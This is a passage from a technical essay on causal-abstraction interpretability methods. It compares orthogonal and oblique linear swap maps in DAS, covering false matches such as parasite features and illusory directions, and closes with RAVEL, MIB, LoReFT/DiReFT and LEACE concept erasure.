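X isn't always symmetric, though Grant and colleagues say it is, and so does *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, which reuses it. A product of two symmetric matrices is symmetric only if they commute. For example, if the part in brackets has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and S has 1 and −1 on its diagonal, X has rows (2, −1) and (1, −2). The mistake doesn't affect the results, because a swap only needs X to be invertible.

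More importantly, the formula doesn't produce every invertible matrix. It cannot produce a 90-degree rotation, for example, and it excludes nearly all the swaps that DAS can make. To see this, consider the projector P = X⁻¹DX for a swap that replaces one coordinate, and let G be the part of the formula in brackets. The entries of S cancel on the diagonal of P, so its first diagonal entry is G₁₁(G⁻¹)₁₁, which is at least 1 for any G of this form. An orthogonal swap along a unit vector u has u₁² in that position, which is less than 1 unless u points along the first neuron's axis. Exchanging that neuron is therefore the only orthogonal swap the formula allows. Adding up the first k diagonal entries gives the same result for swaps of k coordinates.

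In the "and" network, for instance, the correct swap along (0.94, 0.34) has a first entry of 0.88, so X cannot express it. The study's linear maps therefore do not include rotations as a special case, and a low score for X would not rule out a good match under some other linear map. The restriction may matter little in a 128-dimensional state that varies mostly along a few directions, because the map only has to behave correctly along those. The linear maps scored higher than the orthogonal ones or within 0.1 percentage points of them in every comparison between Up-Down and Up-Up.

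### How the two maps scored

The table gives the IIA in percent for two of the variants:

| Network and variable | Multi-Object, orthogonal | Multi-Object, linear | Same-Object, orthogonal | Same-Object, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Count (Up-Down) | 95 | 99 | 37 | 99 |
| GRU, Phase (Up-Down) | 94 | 99 | 37 | 99 |
| GRU, Demo Count (Up-Up) | 48 | 92 | 25 | 97 |
| GRU, Resp Count (Up-Up) | 42 | 92 | 40 | 98 |
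| LSTM, Count (Up-Down) | 99 | 99 | 96 | 99 |
| LSTM, Phase (Up-Down) | 99 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| LSTM, Demo Count (Up-Up) | 54 | 98 | 86 | 98 |
| LSTM, Resp Count (Up-Up) | 54 | 99 | 80 | 97 |

On Multi-Object, the orthogonal maps score clearly higher for Up-Down than for Up-Up. The linear maps improve the Up-Down scores only slightly but raise the Up-Up scores from about 50% to more than 90%. Results on Single-Object are similar, with linear maps reaching at least 98% for every variable.

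The largest gains are in the Same-Object GRUs, where no variable scores above 40% with an orthogonal map and all four reach at least 97% with a linear one. The LSTMs solve the same task in a way that suits orthogonal maps much better, so the task alone doesn't explain why those maps fail in the GRUs.

Overlap may not explain all of the gain either. The orthogonal maps scored 37% for Phase in the Same-Object GRUs, below the 50% scored by changing nothing. A rotation could probably have come close to 50% by swapping coordinates that hardly affect the output. Training minimises the prediction error on individual tokens, while IIA requires the whole answer to be right, so training may have settled on a rotation that scores poorly on IIA. Part of the gain from 37% to 99% could therefore reflect easier training. A cleaner test would start from a rotation and gradually loosen the limit on the condition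 number κ, so that each step allowed every map the previous one did.

Grant and colleagues also trained linear maps that swap only one coordinate, with these results in percent:

| Variable | GRU, Multi-Object | GRU, Same-Object | LSTM, Multi-Object | LSTM, Same-Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 94 | 68 | 92 | 86 |
| Phase | 86 | 87 | 96 | 86 |
| Demo Count | 76 | 51 | 91 | 78 |
| Resp Count | 83 | 89 | 95 | 90 |

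For Count in the Same-Object GRUs, the score drops from 99% to 68%. One representation vector and one probe vector don't capture the count in these networks, even at the best angle training found. The successful swaps replaced at least 16 coordinates.

### A third algorithm as a control

Grant and colleagues plotted the GRU states along the two directions in which they vary most. In a Multi-Object GRU, the state moves along a line during the demonstration, jumps sideways at the trigger and returns along a parallel line, as expected under Up-Down. In a Same-Object GRU, the state jumps to the start of a second line and moves along it in the same direction as before. Its step size during the response depends on the number of demonstration tokens, which fits neither Up-Down nor Up-Up.

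They therefore wrote a third algorithm, Increment-Up, to resemble this pattern. Its Progress variable rises by 1 with each demonstration token and returns to zero at the trigger. If there were n demonstration tokens, each response then adds 20/n, and the algorithm stops when Progress reaches 20. With four demonstration tokens, for example, Progress goes through 5, 10, 15 and 20.

With linear maps, the IIA for Progress was 72.2% in a Multi-Object GRU and 89.4% in a Same-Object GRU. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that linear maps cannot match a network to just any algorithm. But this control used only one network per task, and 89.4% is still far above the IIA of orthogonal maps for Up-Down on Same-Object.

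The choice of map may change which algorithm looks best. In the Same-Object GRU, Progress reached 58.1% and Count 37% with an orthogonal map, while Progress reached 89% and Count 99% with linear maps. The Count figures are averages over five networks and the Progress figures come from one, so this reversal is only suggestive.

One possible explanation for the lower linear scores is the arithmetic in the algorithms. Count is Demo Count minus Resp Count, which a linear map can compute. During the response, Progress is 20 times Resp Count divided by Demo Count, and a linear map cannot divide two variables. Increment-Up is therefore a good test of whether linear maps can match an algorithm whose variables are not linear combinations of the network's variables, but a weaker test of whether they can separate algorithms as closely related as Up-Down and Up-Up.

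### Why a higher score can be less informative

Grant and colleagues explain that linear maps have an advantage because they can express one variable in terms of the others. When the Count and Phase subspaces overlap, such a map can subtract Phase's contribution from the reading of Count, just as the probe vector b₁ subtracted feature 2's contribution in the two-feature example.

The same flexibility allows one network to match both algorithms. Suppose a network ran Up-Up, with a representation vector for each of its two counts. A linear swap could read Demo Count minus Resp Count and write the change along the vector for Demo Count. The network would then give the right number of responses, because the stopping point depends only on the difference. A high score for Count is therefore compatible with either algorithm. The evidence against Up-Up has to come from low scores for Demo Count and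 Resp Count, but linear maps raise those scores.

The reverse case is different because the two counts cannot be recovered from their difference. Count is 2 after five demonstrations and three responses, and also after three demonstrations and one response. If a swap sets Demo Count to 6, the network should give three more responses in the first case and five more in the second. If the network's state held only Count and Phase, the two activations would be identical and no map could produce both results. The linear score of 92% for Demo Count in the Multi-Object GRUs therefore implies that their states also contain some information about the separate counts.

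The networks may not use that information. A linear map could read a faint trace of Demo Count that has no effect on the output, then write along the direction that controls when the network stops. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. Grant and colleagues therefore conclude only that Count and Phase in the Same-Object GRUs are recoverable through a linear map and can control the output, not that these networks have distinct Count and Phase variables in the way the Multi-Object networks do.

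Linear maps with high IIA can also produce very different swapped activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* used simulated data and linear maps of the same form to compare training on outputs with training that keeps swapped activations close to natural ones. Both gave an IIA above 99%, but training on outputs left the swapped activations more than four times as far from the natural distribution.

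### Wider networks and the role of superposition

In Multi-Object GRUs, the IIA for Count with orthogonal maps tended to rise with state size. Grant and colleagues didn't investigate why, but they suggest that any two subspaces are more likely to be perpendicular in a larger space. This fits the 1/√d rule, which gives a typical overlap between random directions of 0.22 in 20 dimensions and 0.09 in 128. But at the same width, Same-Object GRUs scored 37% while Multi-Object GRUs scored 95%, so width cannot be the only factor. Measuring the angles between the learned subspaces at each width would test the suggestion.

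In a small LSTM with only 20 dimensions, exchanging the two neurons that tracked the count most closely gave an IIA of 40%. Exchanging a single coordinate after applying a linear map gave 83% for Count and 85% for Phase. The Phase reading still shifted somewhat with the count, so the map had not removed all the interference.

The errors in a 128-dimensional Multi-Object GRU are also consistent with overlap. Orthogonal swaps failed more often when the counts in the base and source were further apart. An orthogonal swap along a probe vector would behave this way, because its error in the other feature grows with the size of the change it makes. But the swaps also failed more often for large counts, which are rarer in the training data for both the network and the map, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of overlap from that of limited training data.

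These networks are small and perform one narrow task, and the results don't extend directly to transformers. Grant and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers, but tested them only with orthogonal maps. When they replaced the whole state at one position after the first layer, transformers on the Multi-Object task continued with their original answer 96% of the time. These transformers recompute the count from the earlier tokens at every step instead of keeping a running count that a swap could change.

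The counting experiments also don't test how much an oblique map helps in superposition, when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Two variables can overlap even in a network with plenty of unused dimensions. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) found that swapping as few as four of the 128 dimensions was enough to transfer the behaviour of Multi-Object GRUs.

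## False matches that extra linear freedom allows

Swapping a one-dimensional variable uses the projector abᵀ. An oblique map allows any vectors a and b with b·a = 1, even if the network doesn't connect what b reads with what a changes. A high score, such as the one for Demo Count in the counting networks, may therefore reflect a connection that the swap created.

### Reading one feature and writing another

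Sutter and colleagues illustrate the problem with grammatical agreement. In English, a verb agrees with its subject in number ("the key is", "the keys are") but not in gender. An example of a false hypothesis is that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

Suppose a layer stores gender in its first coordinate (−1 for a man, 1 for a woman) and number in its second (−1 for singular, 1 for plural). Later layers output "are" when the second coordinate is positive, and gender does not affect the verb. The base is "The man next to the counter", with activation (−1, −1), and the source is "The woman next to the counter", with activation (1, −1).

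A swap with b = (1, 0) and a = (1, 1) reads a difference of 2 and adds (2, 2). The result is (1, 1), so the network outputs "are", as the false hypothesis predicts. Exchanging base and source gives (−1, −3), and the network outputs "is", which also fits the hypothesis.

The condition b·a = 1 is easy to meet. For any probe vector b and any steering vector that isn't parallel to it, a can be any amount of the steering vector plus the multiple of b that brings the dot product to 1. In the example, the added multiple of b changes only the gender coordinate, which doesn't affect the verb.

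The condition number κ of the map limits how strongly a swap can link two unrelated directions. Let r and s be perpendicular unit vectors, where r separates the inputs and s steers the output. The projector is P = (I + S)/2, where S = W⁻¹(2D − I)W lengthens a vector by a factor of at most κ. A difference of length 1 along r therefore moves the activation along s by s·Pr = (s·Sr)/2, which is at most κ/2.

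An orthogonal map (κ = 1) can thus convert at most half of a difference in gender into a change in number. In the example, that would move the second coordinate from −1 to 0, which is exactly on the boundary. With κ = 2, a swap can convert the whole difference, and without a limit on κ, it can amplify even a faint trace of gender enough to control the verb.

### Parasite features in language models

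Sutter and colleagues define a parasite feature as a false match built from two directions that operate independently in the network. A discriminative direction separates the inputs by the value of the hypothesised variable, and a steering direction changes the output as the variable should. They don't define independence formally but offer two signs of it. One is that the two directions concern unrelated properties of the training data, and the other is that moving along the discriminative direction doesn't shift the boundary at which the steering direction changes the output.

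Their first theorem gives conditions under which some invertible linear map matches the network to the false algorithm. Both directions must exist and must not be parallel, and the inputs must form clear enough groups. To see why the grouping matters, let g be the distance that a swap moves the activation along the steering direction for each unit of difference along the discriminative one. For inputs with different values of the variable, g must be large enough to carry the activation across the output boundary. For inputs with the same value, g must be small enough that the remaining variation within the group doesn't do so. The condition is:

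(M + τ)/(2δ) < g < gap/spread

Here M is the largest distance from zero of any natural activation along the steering direction, and τ is the distance from zero at which the output changes. The two groups lie beyond −δ and δ along the discriminative direction, and "spread" is the largest difference within a group. "Gap" is the smallest distance between a natural activation and an output boundary. If M = 1, τ = 0.2, δ = 0.9, gap = 0.8 and spread = 0.2, any g between 0.67 and 4 satisfies the condition. The condition doesn't depend on whether the network connects the two directions.

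The proof also requires the network to give the algorithm's answer when nothing is swapped. A network that writes "is" after "the woman" doesn't meet this requirement if the algorithm's answer is "are". A swap between two feminine subjects should then produce "are", but the subjects have no difference in gender that could change the verb. Sutter and colleagues therefore required only that swaps between subjects of the same gender leave the output unchanged in their agreement experiment.

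They tested the theory with "rotation+linear" maps, which rotate the activation and then apply an invertible 2-by-2 matrix to the first two coordinates. The swap exchanges only the first coordinate. They describe these maps as only marginally more expressive than rotations, but for one-coordinate swaps the maps already include every oblique map. The vectors a and b always lie in a common plane, so the rotation can bring that plane onto the first two coordinates, and the 2-by-2 matrix can then produce any angle between a and b.

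In Pythia-1b, a small open language model, these maps made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural more strongly than rotations did. The second experiment tested two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which answers more than 99% of the problems correctly. One hypothesis from an interpretability benchmark was that the model might use a carry-one variable, which is true when the ones digits add up to more than 9. For example, 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so copying the variable's value from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable in this model, but rotation+linear maps achieved high accuracy.

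Three checks suggest that the map created this match. Sutter and colleagues first moved activations to different points in the plane of the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Moving them to one region added 10 to the answer, and moving them to another subtracted 10. The original prompts formed two groups, those that needed a carry and those that didn't, but both groups lay in a region between these two, where the answer didn't change. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of map on real subject-verb agreement. In that map, singular and plural subjects each lay in the region that produced their own verb form.

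The plots also showed the discriminative and steering directions at right angles in the false matches, which Sutter and colleagues treat as a sign of a parasite feature. The position of the prompts is better evidence, because rescaling the coordinate that isn't swapped would change the angle in the plot without changing any swap, but it wouldn't move a prompt from one output region to another.

As another check, they deleted the plane from the activation. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. The plane therefore contributes little to normal addition, although later layers may compensate for the deletion.

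In the most telling check, Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make the carry variable change the answer by n instead of 10, for every n from 1 to 9. All of them reached at least 96.6%. It is implausible that a carry adds 3 to a sum, but the swaps support that hypothesis almost as well as the plausible one. The high score for 10 is therefore almost no evidence that the model has a carry variable, though the model may still store one in a nonlinear form.

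They obtained a similar result with sentences of the form "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The model should judge the sentiment from the adjectives, but a trained map made its judgement depend on whether the noun concerned food or entertainment. On words not seen in training, a swap made the intended answer about 37 times more probable relative to the alternative. Testing on new words doesn't reveal this kind of false match, because the model does distinguish food from entertainment and does have a direction that controls its judgement.

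Allowing nonlinear maps makes the problem much worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that some invertible map matches any algorithm to any network that solves the task, provided that the possible inputs can be listed, every layer keeps different inputs distinct and can lead to every output, and the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a map or that the map would work on new inputs, but their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. Nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA even on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task of completing sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave milk to" with the right name. Orthogonal maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

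### Orthogonal maps can also find false matches

A second theorem in *Parasite Features* gives conditions under which a rotation is enough. The swap uses one direction that mixes the discriminative and steering directions equally. A rotation can convert at most half of a difference, so the groups must be farther apart than in the oblique case. In the notation above, δ must exceed M + τ, and the variation within each group must also be small. The earlier illustration does not meet the first condition, because δ is 0.9 and M + τ is 1.2.

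False matches sometimes occur in language models. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best rotation made the verb form predicted by the false gender rule about 8 times more probable relative to the other form, and the best rotation+linear map made it 17 times more probable. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were 13 times for the rotation and 12 times for the rotation+linear map. Requiring orthogonality therefore weakened this false match in Qwen2-1.5B but not in GPT-2 Medium.

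*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had already described how a single direction can produce a false match. That direction mixes a disconnected direction, whose value differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output, with a dormant direction, whose value can change the output but is the same for both inputs. An orthogonal swap along the mixture picks up the difference in the disconnected part and adds half of it to the dormant part.

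Their small example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden layer holds (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the number. With x = 1 in the base and x = 5 in the source, three different swaps give the right answer:

| What the swap replaces | Hidden layer after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
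| The whole activation | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap leaves the third neuron at its old value and activates the second, which is otherwise zero for every input. The swap produces the right answer through a pathway that the network never uses on its own.

Makelov and colleagues argue that this should happen often in the MLP layers of transformers. Because an MLP layer has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, its output weights send many directions to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least 10,240 of each MLP's 14,336 activation dimensions are disconnected. If a feature passes through the residual stream from one component to another, an MLP between them is likely to respond to it along some of these dimensions. The same MLP can usually also write along the feature's direction in the stream, which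 supplies the dormant part. Makelov and colleagues consider swaps in the residual stream itself less prone to the problem.

They also connect the illusion to model editing, which changes a stored fact by adding a rank-one matrix to a layer's weights. One-dimensional swaps correspond approximately to such edits, so an edit can also succeed by activating a dormant route. This could explain why editing sometimes works in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

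*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) disputes both the name "illusion" and the evidence for it. Makelov and colleagues test a direction by removing its disconnected part and repeating the swap with what remains. They treat a large loss of effect as a sign of illusion. Wu and colleagues apply this test to the third neuron in the copying network, the obviously correct choice. Removing the disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) from its vector (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, an 80% loss of effect. The illusory direction loses only 60%, so it scores better on the test than the correct one.

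This result depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, swapping along it produces the full change of 4 for both directions, and the test detects no illusion in either. In this small network, the test fails to identify the illusory direction with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that a faithful direction will usually have a disconnected part, so finding such a part doesn't discredit a match. Inputs vary along whatever directions the earlier layers produce, and nothing makes these perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues regard the effects as facts about how the network represents information, not as illusions.

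Wu and colleagues also question how strong the effects in language models were. In GPT-2 Small, the MLP directions that Makelov and colleagues found reached an IIA of at most 4.2% on the task of choosing between two names. Makelov and colleagues relied mainly on how much a swap reduced the gap between the two names' scores. Wu and colleagues point out that this gap can halve without changing the answer, for example when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

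The objection to the test is sound, but the swap along (1, 1, 0) is still not a good description of how the network copies a number. Wu and colleagues are right that the direction can control the output, which is all that IIA measures, but Makelov and colleagues are also right that the network doesn't use the direction on ordinary inputs.

The two-feature example shows how an orthogonal map can be perfect by this measure and still misrepresent the activation. We add a third coordinate that is zero for every input, so the representation vectors are a₁ = (1, 0, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Suppose the next layer reads the features by taking dot products with (1, −0.75, 1) and (0, 1.25, 0.9375). On natural activations, these dot products are exactly z₁ and z₂.

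The two read vectors are perpendicular, although the representation vectors are not. For every pair of inputs, an orthogonal swap along (1, −0.75, 1) therefore changes the reading of feature 1 by the right amount and leaves the reading of feature 2 unchanged. With feature 2 in the base and feature 1 in the source, the swap gives (0.99, 0.51, 0.39). The next layer reads this as (1, 1), which is correct.

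But an input with both features would produce (1.6, 0.8, 0). The swapped activation lies outside the plane that contains all natural activations, and the third coordinate, which is zero for every natural input, accounts for 39% of the change in the reading of feature 1. An oblique swap that has the same read vector but writes along a₁ produces exactly (1.6, 0.8, 0). In this example, the orthogonality requirement therefore excludes the faithful map and accepts one that relies on a dormant direction.

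### Comparing a learned swap with the whole activation

Replacing the whole activation involves no training, so it shows how much information the network itself passes on from that location. Tanyel and Ayvaz use it as a reference for learned swaps. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole. Swapping one part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if swapping the other parts moves the output in the opposite direction.

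In their two-dimensional version of the illusion, the activations differ by (1, 0) and the gradient of the output score is (0, 1), so swapping the whole activation has no effect. An orthogonal swap along the direction halfway between these two vectors raises the score by 1/2, and a swap along the remaining direction lowers it by 1/2. The learned direction therefore seems to control the output, even though the full difference between the activations doesn't affect it.

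The effects also add up for oblique parts, because the projectors of all the parts sum to the identity matrix. The difference lies in how large one part can become. If w is the gradient and Δ is the difference between the activations, the formula P = (I + S)/2 limits the effect of any part to:

(w·Δ + κ|w||Δ|)/2

With κ = 1, this is the maximum that Tanyel and Ayvaz derive for an orthogonal swap on a single pair of inputs. At the last activation before the output, they measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees between the average change and the direction that controls the answer. At that angle, an orthogonal swap can have up to 3.3 times the effect of the whole activation, and an oblique swap with κ = 2 can have up to 6.1 times.

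Tanyel and Ayvaz tested one-dimensional orthogonal maps on 90 tasks and fourteen language models. They measured effects in units of the total effect, which is the change in the log odds of the two answers when the source input replaces the base input entirely. At the last activation, where swapping the whole activation always gives exactly 1, DAS with its usual loss gave per-model medians of 1.64 to 3.00. That loss rewards any further increase in the probability of the source's answer. When they instead trained the same kind of map to match the total effect, the median result was only 3% away from 1, so the excess came largely from the training objective.

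Inside the network, DAS had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position (about 90%) in six small models. At 4,300 combinations, DAS changed the output even though swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another position in the same layer. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04.

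One example comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B, which judges a review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished". The table gives the effect of each swap, using the stronger of the two ways of swapping the whole activation. It also shows how much of the learned effect disappears when later layers must keep the attention weights they had without the swap:

| Place | Whole activation | DAS | DAS effect lost with fixed attention |
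|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 89% |
| Second "I", layer 16 | about 0 | 0.05 | 88% |
| Last word, last layer | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |

At "cherished" in layer 10, the network passes on little that affects the answer, but swapping along the direction DAS finds makes later layers attend more to that word. The swap sends information along a route the network hardly uses on the original inputs. Across all places in the six models, holding the attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess.

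Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of swapping the whole activation beside the effect of every learned swap. If the learned swap has a larger effect, the excess shouldn't count as stronger evidence. A successful learned swap doesn't show that the network uses that location if swapping the whole activation there has no effect.

This check works best when the expected answer is the source's own answer, as it was in these tasks. In a test of carry-one, the expected answer for a base of 91 and a source of 29 is 81, but swapping the whole activation also transfers the other digits. To avoid this, the source would have to differ from the base only in the variable under test, which isn't always possible. The check can also miss a false match whose effect has the right size. In the copying network, swapping either the illusory direction or the whole activation produces exactly 5.

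### Activations that no input produces

Another way to detect false matches is to look at the swapped activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that swaps often produce activations outside the natural range. For example, if the natural activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1, swapping one coordinate between (1, 0) and (0, 1) can produce (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. With enough swaps, some activations will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes of the swapped coordinates.

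Many claims still hold if such divergence has no effect on later layers. It becomes a problem when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. The paper constructs a layer with three ReLU units in which the third is zero for all natural activations of classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to one activation of class B makes the network output A, as intended, but only because the third unit rises to 0.5.

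The effect can also appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a separate input normally has to exceed 1.25 before the network outputs C, but the intervention lowers that threshold to 0.75. An experiment that keeps this input low would count the intervention as a success without detecting the change.

To reduce divergence, the paper adds a term to the training loss that penalises the distance and angle between each swapped activation and a target. The target is the average of natural activations that have the variable values the swapped activation should have. The high-level algorithm already supplies these values, so the term needs no new labels. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, giving this term a small weight brought swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA.

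In simulated data, the paper also trained maps on one group of classes and tested them on another. Maps that kept swapped activations closer to natural ones transferred better, and the divergence remaining in training accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. High divergence can therefore be a sign of a match that won't generalise. But the loss reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and low divergence doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

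Because of this loss, the freedom of an oblique map could be useful. In the three-dimensional example, the target for the swap is (1.6, 0.8, 0). An oblique map can reach it, but the orthogonal map that gives perfect outputs cannot.

The loss would also detect the false gender rule, but only because it uses the values of the variable. The swap from "the man" to "the woman" produced (1, 1), the ordinary activation for "the women", so a general check for unnatural activations would miss it. The feminine subjects in the experiment are all singular, and their average activation is (1, −1). A map that came close to this target would make the network write "is", so it could not also satisfy the false hypothesis.

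Researchers can also trace how the network itself connects the two sides of a variable. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, did this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the task of naming the larger of two numbers. They found one direction for each number, one of them with DAS, and swaps along these directions changed the model's answer. They then identified the attention head that copies the first number to the position of the second, and twelve MLP neurons that compare the two. When they held these neurons at their no-swap values, IIA fell significantly. The swaps therefore worked partly through neurons that also compare the numbers on ordinary inputs, which researchers could not have inferred from a high IIA alone.

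## Evidence from language models

After a language model processes the word "Paris", its activation must supply the country, continent, language or time zone, depending on the question that follows. If the directions for these facts overlap, swapping one may also change others or transfer the wrong amount.

### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for this problem. In one of its examples, the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". Replacing the base's component in the "continent" subspace with the source's should change the model's answer from "Europe" to "Asia". The same replacement on the prompt "People in Paris speak" should not change the answer "French".

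The benchmark scores both requirements and takes the mean as the overall score. The cause score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value for the target attribute. The isolation score is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the base's value for another attribute, averaged over the other attributes. A swap that changed nothing would score near 100% for isolation and near 0% for cause, or about 50% overall.

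Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 23 attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. They swapped parts of the residual stream at the last token of the name, then tested each method on names or prompts that it had not seen in training. These are the overall scores in percent, at the best layer:

| What the swap replaces | New names | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
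| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Selected SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| A subspace found by DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A subspace found by multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Ordinary DAS trains only for the cause score. The multi-task version, which Huang and colleagues introduced, also trains the swap to leave the other attributes unchanged. On new cities, this raised isolation from 51.3% to 89.8% but lowered the cause score from 73.0% to 57.1%.

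Overlap would produce this kind of trade-off. In the two-feature example, an orthogonal swap could avoid errors in one feature only by introducing errors in the other, while an oblique swap avoided errors in both.

But attributes can also be hard to separate because the model derives one from another. Country and language were among the hardest pairs to separate. If later layers derive the language from the country, no map at this layer can change the country without changing the language. Latitude and longitude were also hard to separate. Neither determines the other, so overlap is a more plausible cause, although the model might derive both from the identity of the city. Language and continent could be separated.

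All five supervised methods in the study had difficulty with the same pairs. Huang and colleagues take such patterns as a clue to how the model organises knowledge. However, all five use orthogonal projectors, so we can't tell from their agreement whether an oblique map would do better.

A high isolation score can also come from a swap that does very little. For the past tense of new verbs, ordinary DAS had a cause score of 92.0% and an isolation score of 11.9%, which suggests that it replaced the whole verb. Multi-task DAS scored 88.4% for isolation but only 1.2% for cause, so it had found almost nothing to transfer.

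Isolation also depends on the layer. Under multi-task DAS, isolation of a city's country rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16. If an orthogonal swap works poorly in an early layer, a researcher could therefore try a later layer before trying a more flexible map.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, repeated part of this test on newer models, with three attributes of cities. Half of the prompts ask about the target attribute and half about another, so doing nothing again scores about 50%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layers gave these scores in percent:

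| What the swap replaces | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Selected SAE features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Selected neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| A subspace found by DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |

DAS also scored highest in Gemma 2 2B, with 85%, 67% and 70%. It did much better than no intervention for continents, but only modestly better for countries.

The weak results for SAEs are not evidence against oblique maps, even though an SAE reads with its encoder and writes with separate decoder vectors. The SAEs learned their features without information about the attributes, whereas DAS trained its subspace for the task. In *RAVEL*, swapping features through the SAE also replaced the activation with an imperfect reconstruction. Mueller and colleagues used larger, publicly available SAEs and still found them no better than individual neurons.

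In another of their tasks, a model answers a multiple-choice question. The hypothesis has one variable for the position of the right answer and another for its letter. Where an activation contains both variables, swapping the whole activation cannot separate them. In Gemma 2 2B, whole-activation swaps averaged 44% for position and 61% for the letter across layers, compared with 77% and 95% for DAS. Orthogonal subspaces can therefore separate some variables well in a trained language model.

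That doesn't mean the model stores those variables at right angles. Huang and Hahn's partition makes the subspaces of different variables perpendicular, but both benchmarks give each variable its own projector without that constraint. In *RAVEL*, each subspace could have up to 2,048 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, and three subspaces of that size cannot all be perpendicular. A rotation can also give perfect outputs on features that overlap, as the two-feature example showed.

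An oblique map could improve on DAS's low scores, but a higher score would need a control. Mueller and colleagues also tested the carry-one variable, and DAS reached only 65% at the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Sutter and colleagues' rotation+linear maps did much better, but they matched implausible versions of the carry almost as well.

A comparable control for cities would assign each city a random country and train the same map on those labels. It would have to test the map on new cities, because a map can memorise the cities it trains on. Linear classifiers in *RAVEL* recovered every attribute almost perfectly for familiar names in new prompts, but for new cities they recovered 78% of countries and 13% of longitudes.

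### LoReFT and DiReFT

Two methods for adapting language models look like a test of the orthogonality requirement. *ReFT* introduces LoReFT, which edits an activation in a small subspace, and DiReFT, a variant without orthogonality. With W, W₁ and W₂ as unrestricted r-by-d matrices and β as a vector of r numbers, the edits are:

LoReFT: h_new = h + Rᵀ(Wh + β − Rh)

DiReFT: h_new = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + β)

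The r rows of R are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Multiplying the first formula by R shows that LoReFT sets the coordinates in R's subspace to Wh + β. The component of h perpendicular to the subspace stays the same. DiReFT drops the requirement that the rows be perpendicular and no longer subtracts Rh, which reduces training time.

The two formulas nevertheless describe the same set of edits. Any LoReFT edit is a DiReFT edit with W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R. Conversely, we can write W₂ᵀ as RᵀT, where the rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors whose span contains the rows of W₂, and T is an r-by-r matrix. The DiReFT edit then becomes a LoReFT edit with W = R + TW₁ and Tβ in place of β.

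LoReFT's orthogonality constraint therefore affects only how the edit is parameterized. The matrix W can read along any directions, regardless of which directions R writes along, so LoReFT already has the freedom that distinguishes an oblique swap from an orthogonal one. DAS uses the same R to read and write, so requiring its rows to be perpendicular rules out most swaps.

A difference between LoReFT and DiReFT on a benchmark must come from how easily each formula trains or how well the trained edit generalises, so it cannot show whether a model's variables are perpendicular. Both methods also differ from DAS in their aim. They train an edit to improve the model's answers on a task, while DAS trains a swap to match an algorithm.

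### Why the best eraser is oblique

Concept erasure edits activations so that no linear classifier can detect a property such as gender or part of speech. Earlier methods used orthogonal projectors because an orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of the chosen subspace. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) shows that choosing the subspace more carefully leads to an oblique projector instead.

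The proof starts from the fact that linear classifiers do no better than guessing from the class frequencies exactly when every class has the same average activation. For a property with two classes, let s be the difference between their average activations. A linear map makes the averages equal if and only if it sends s to zero. This condition does not determine the map's range.

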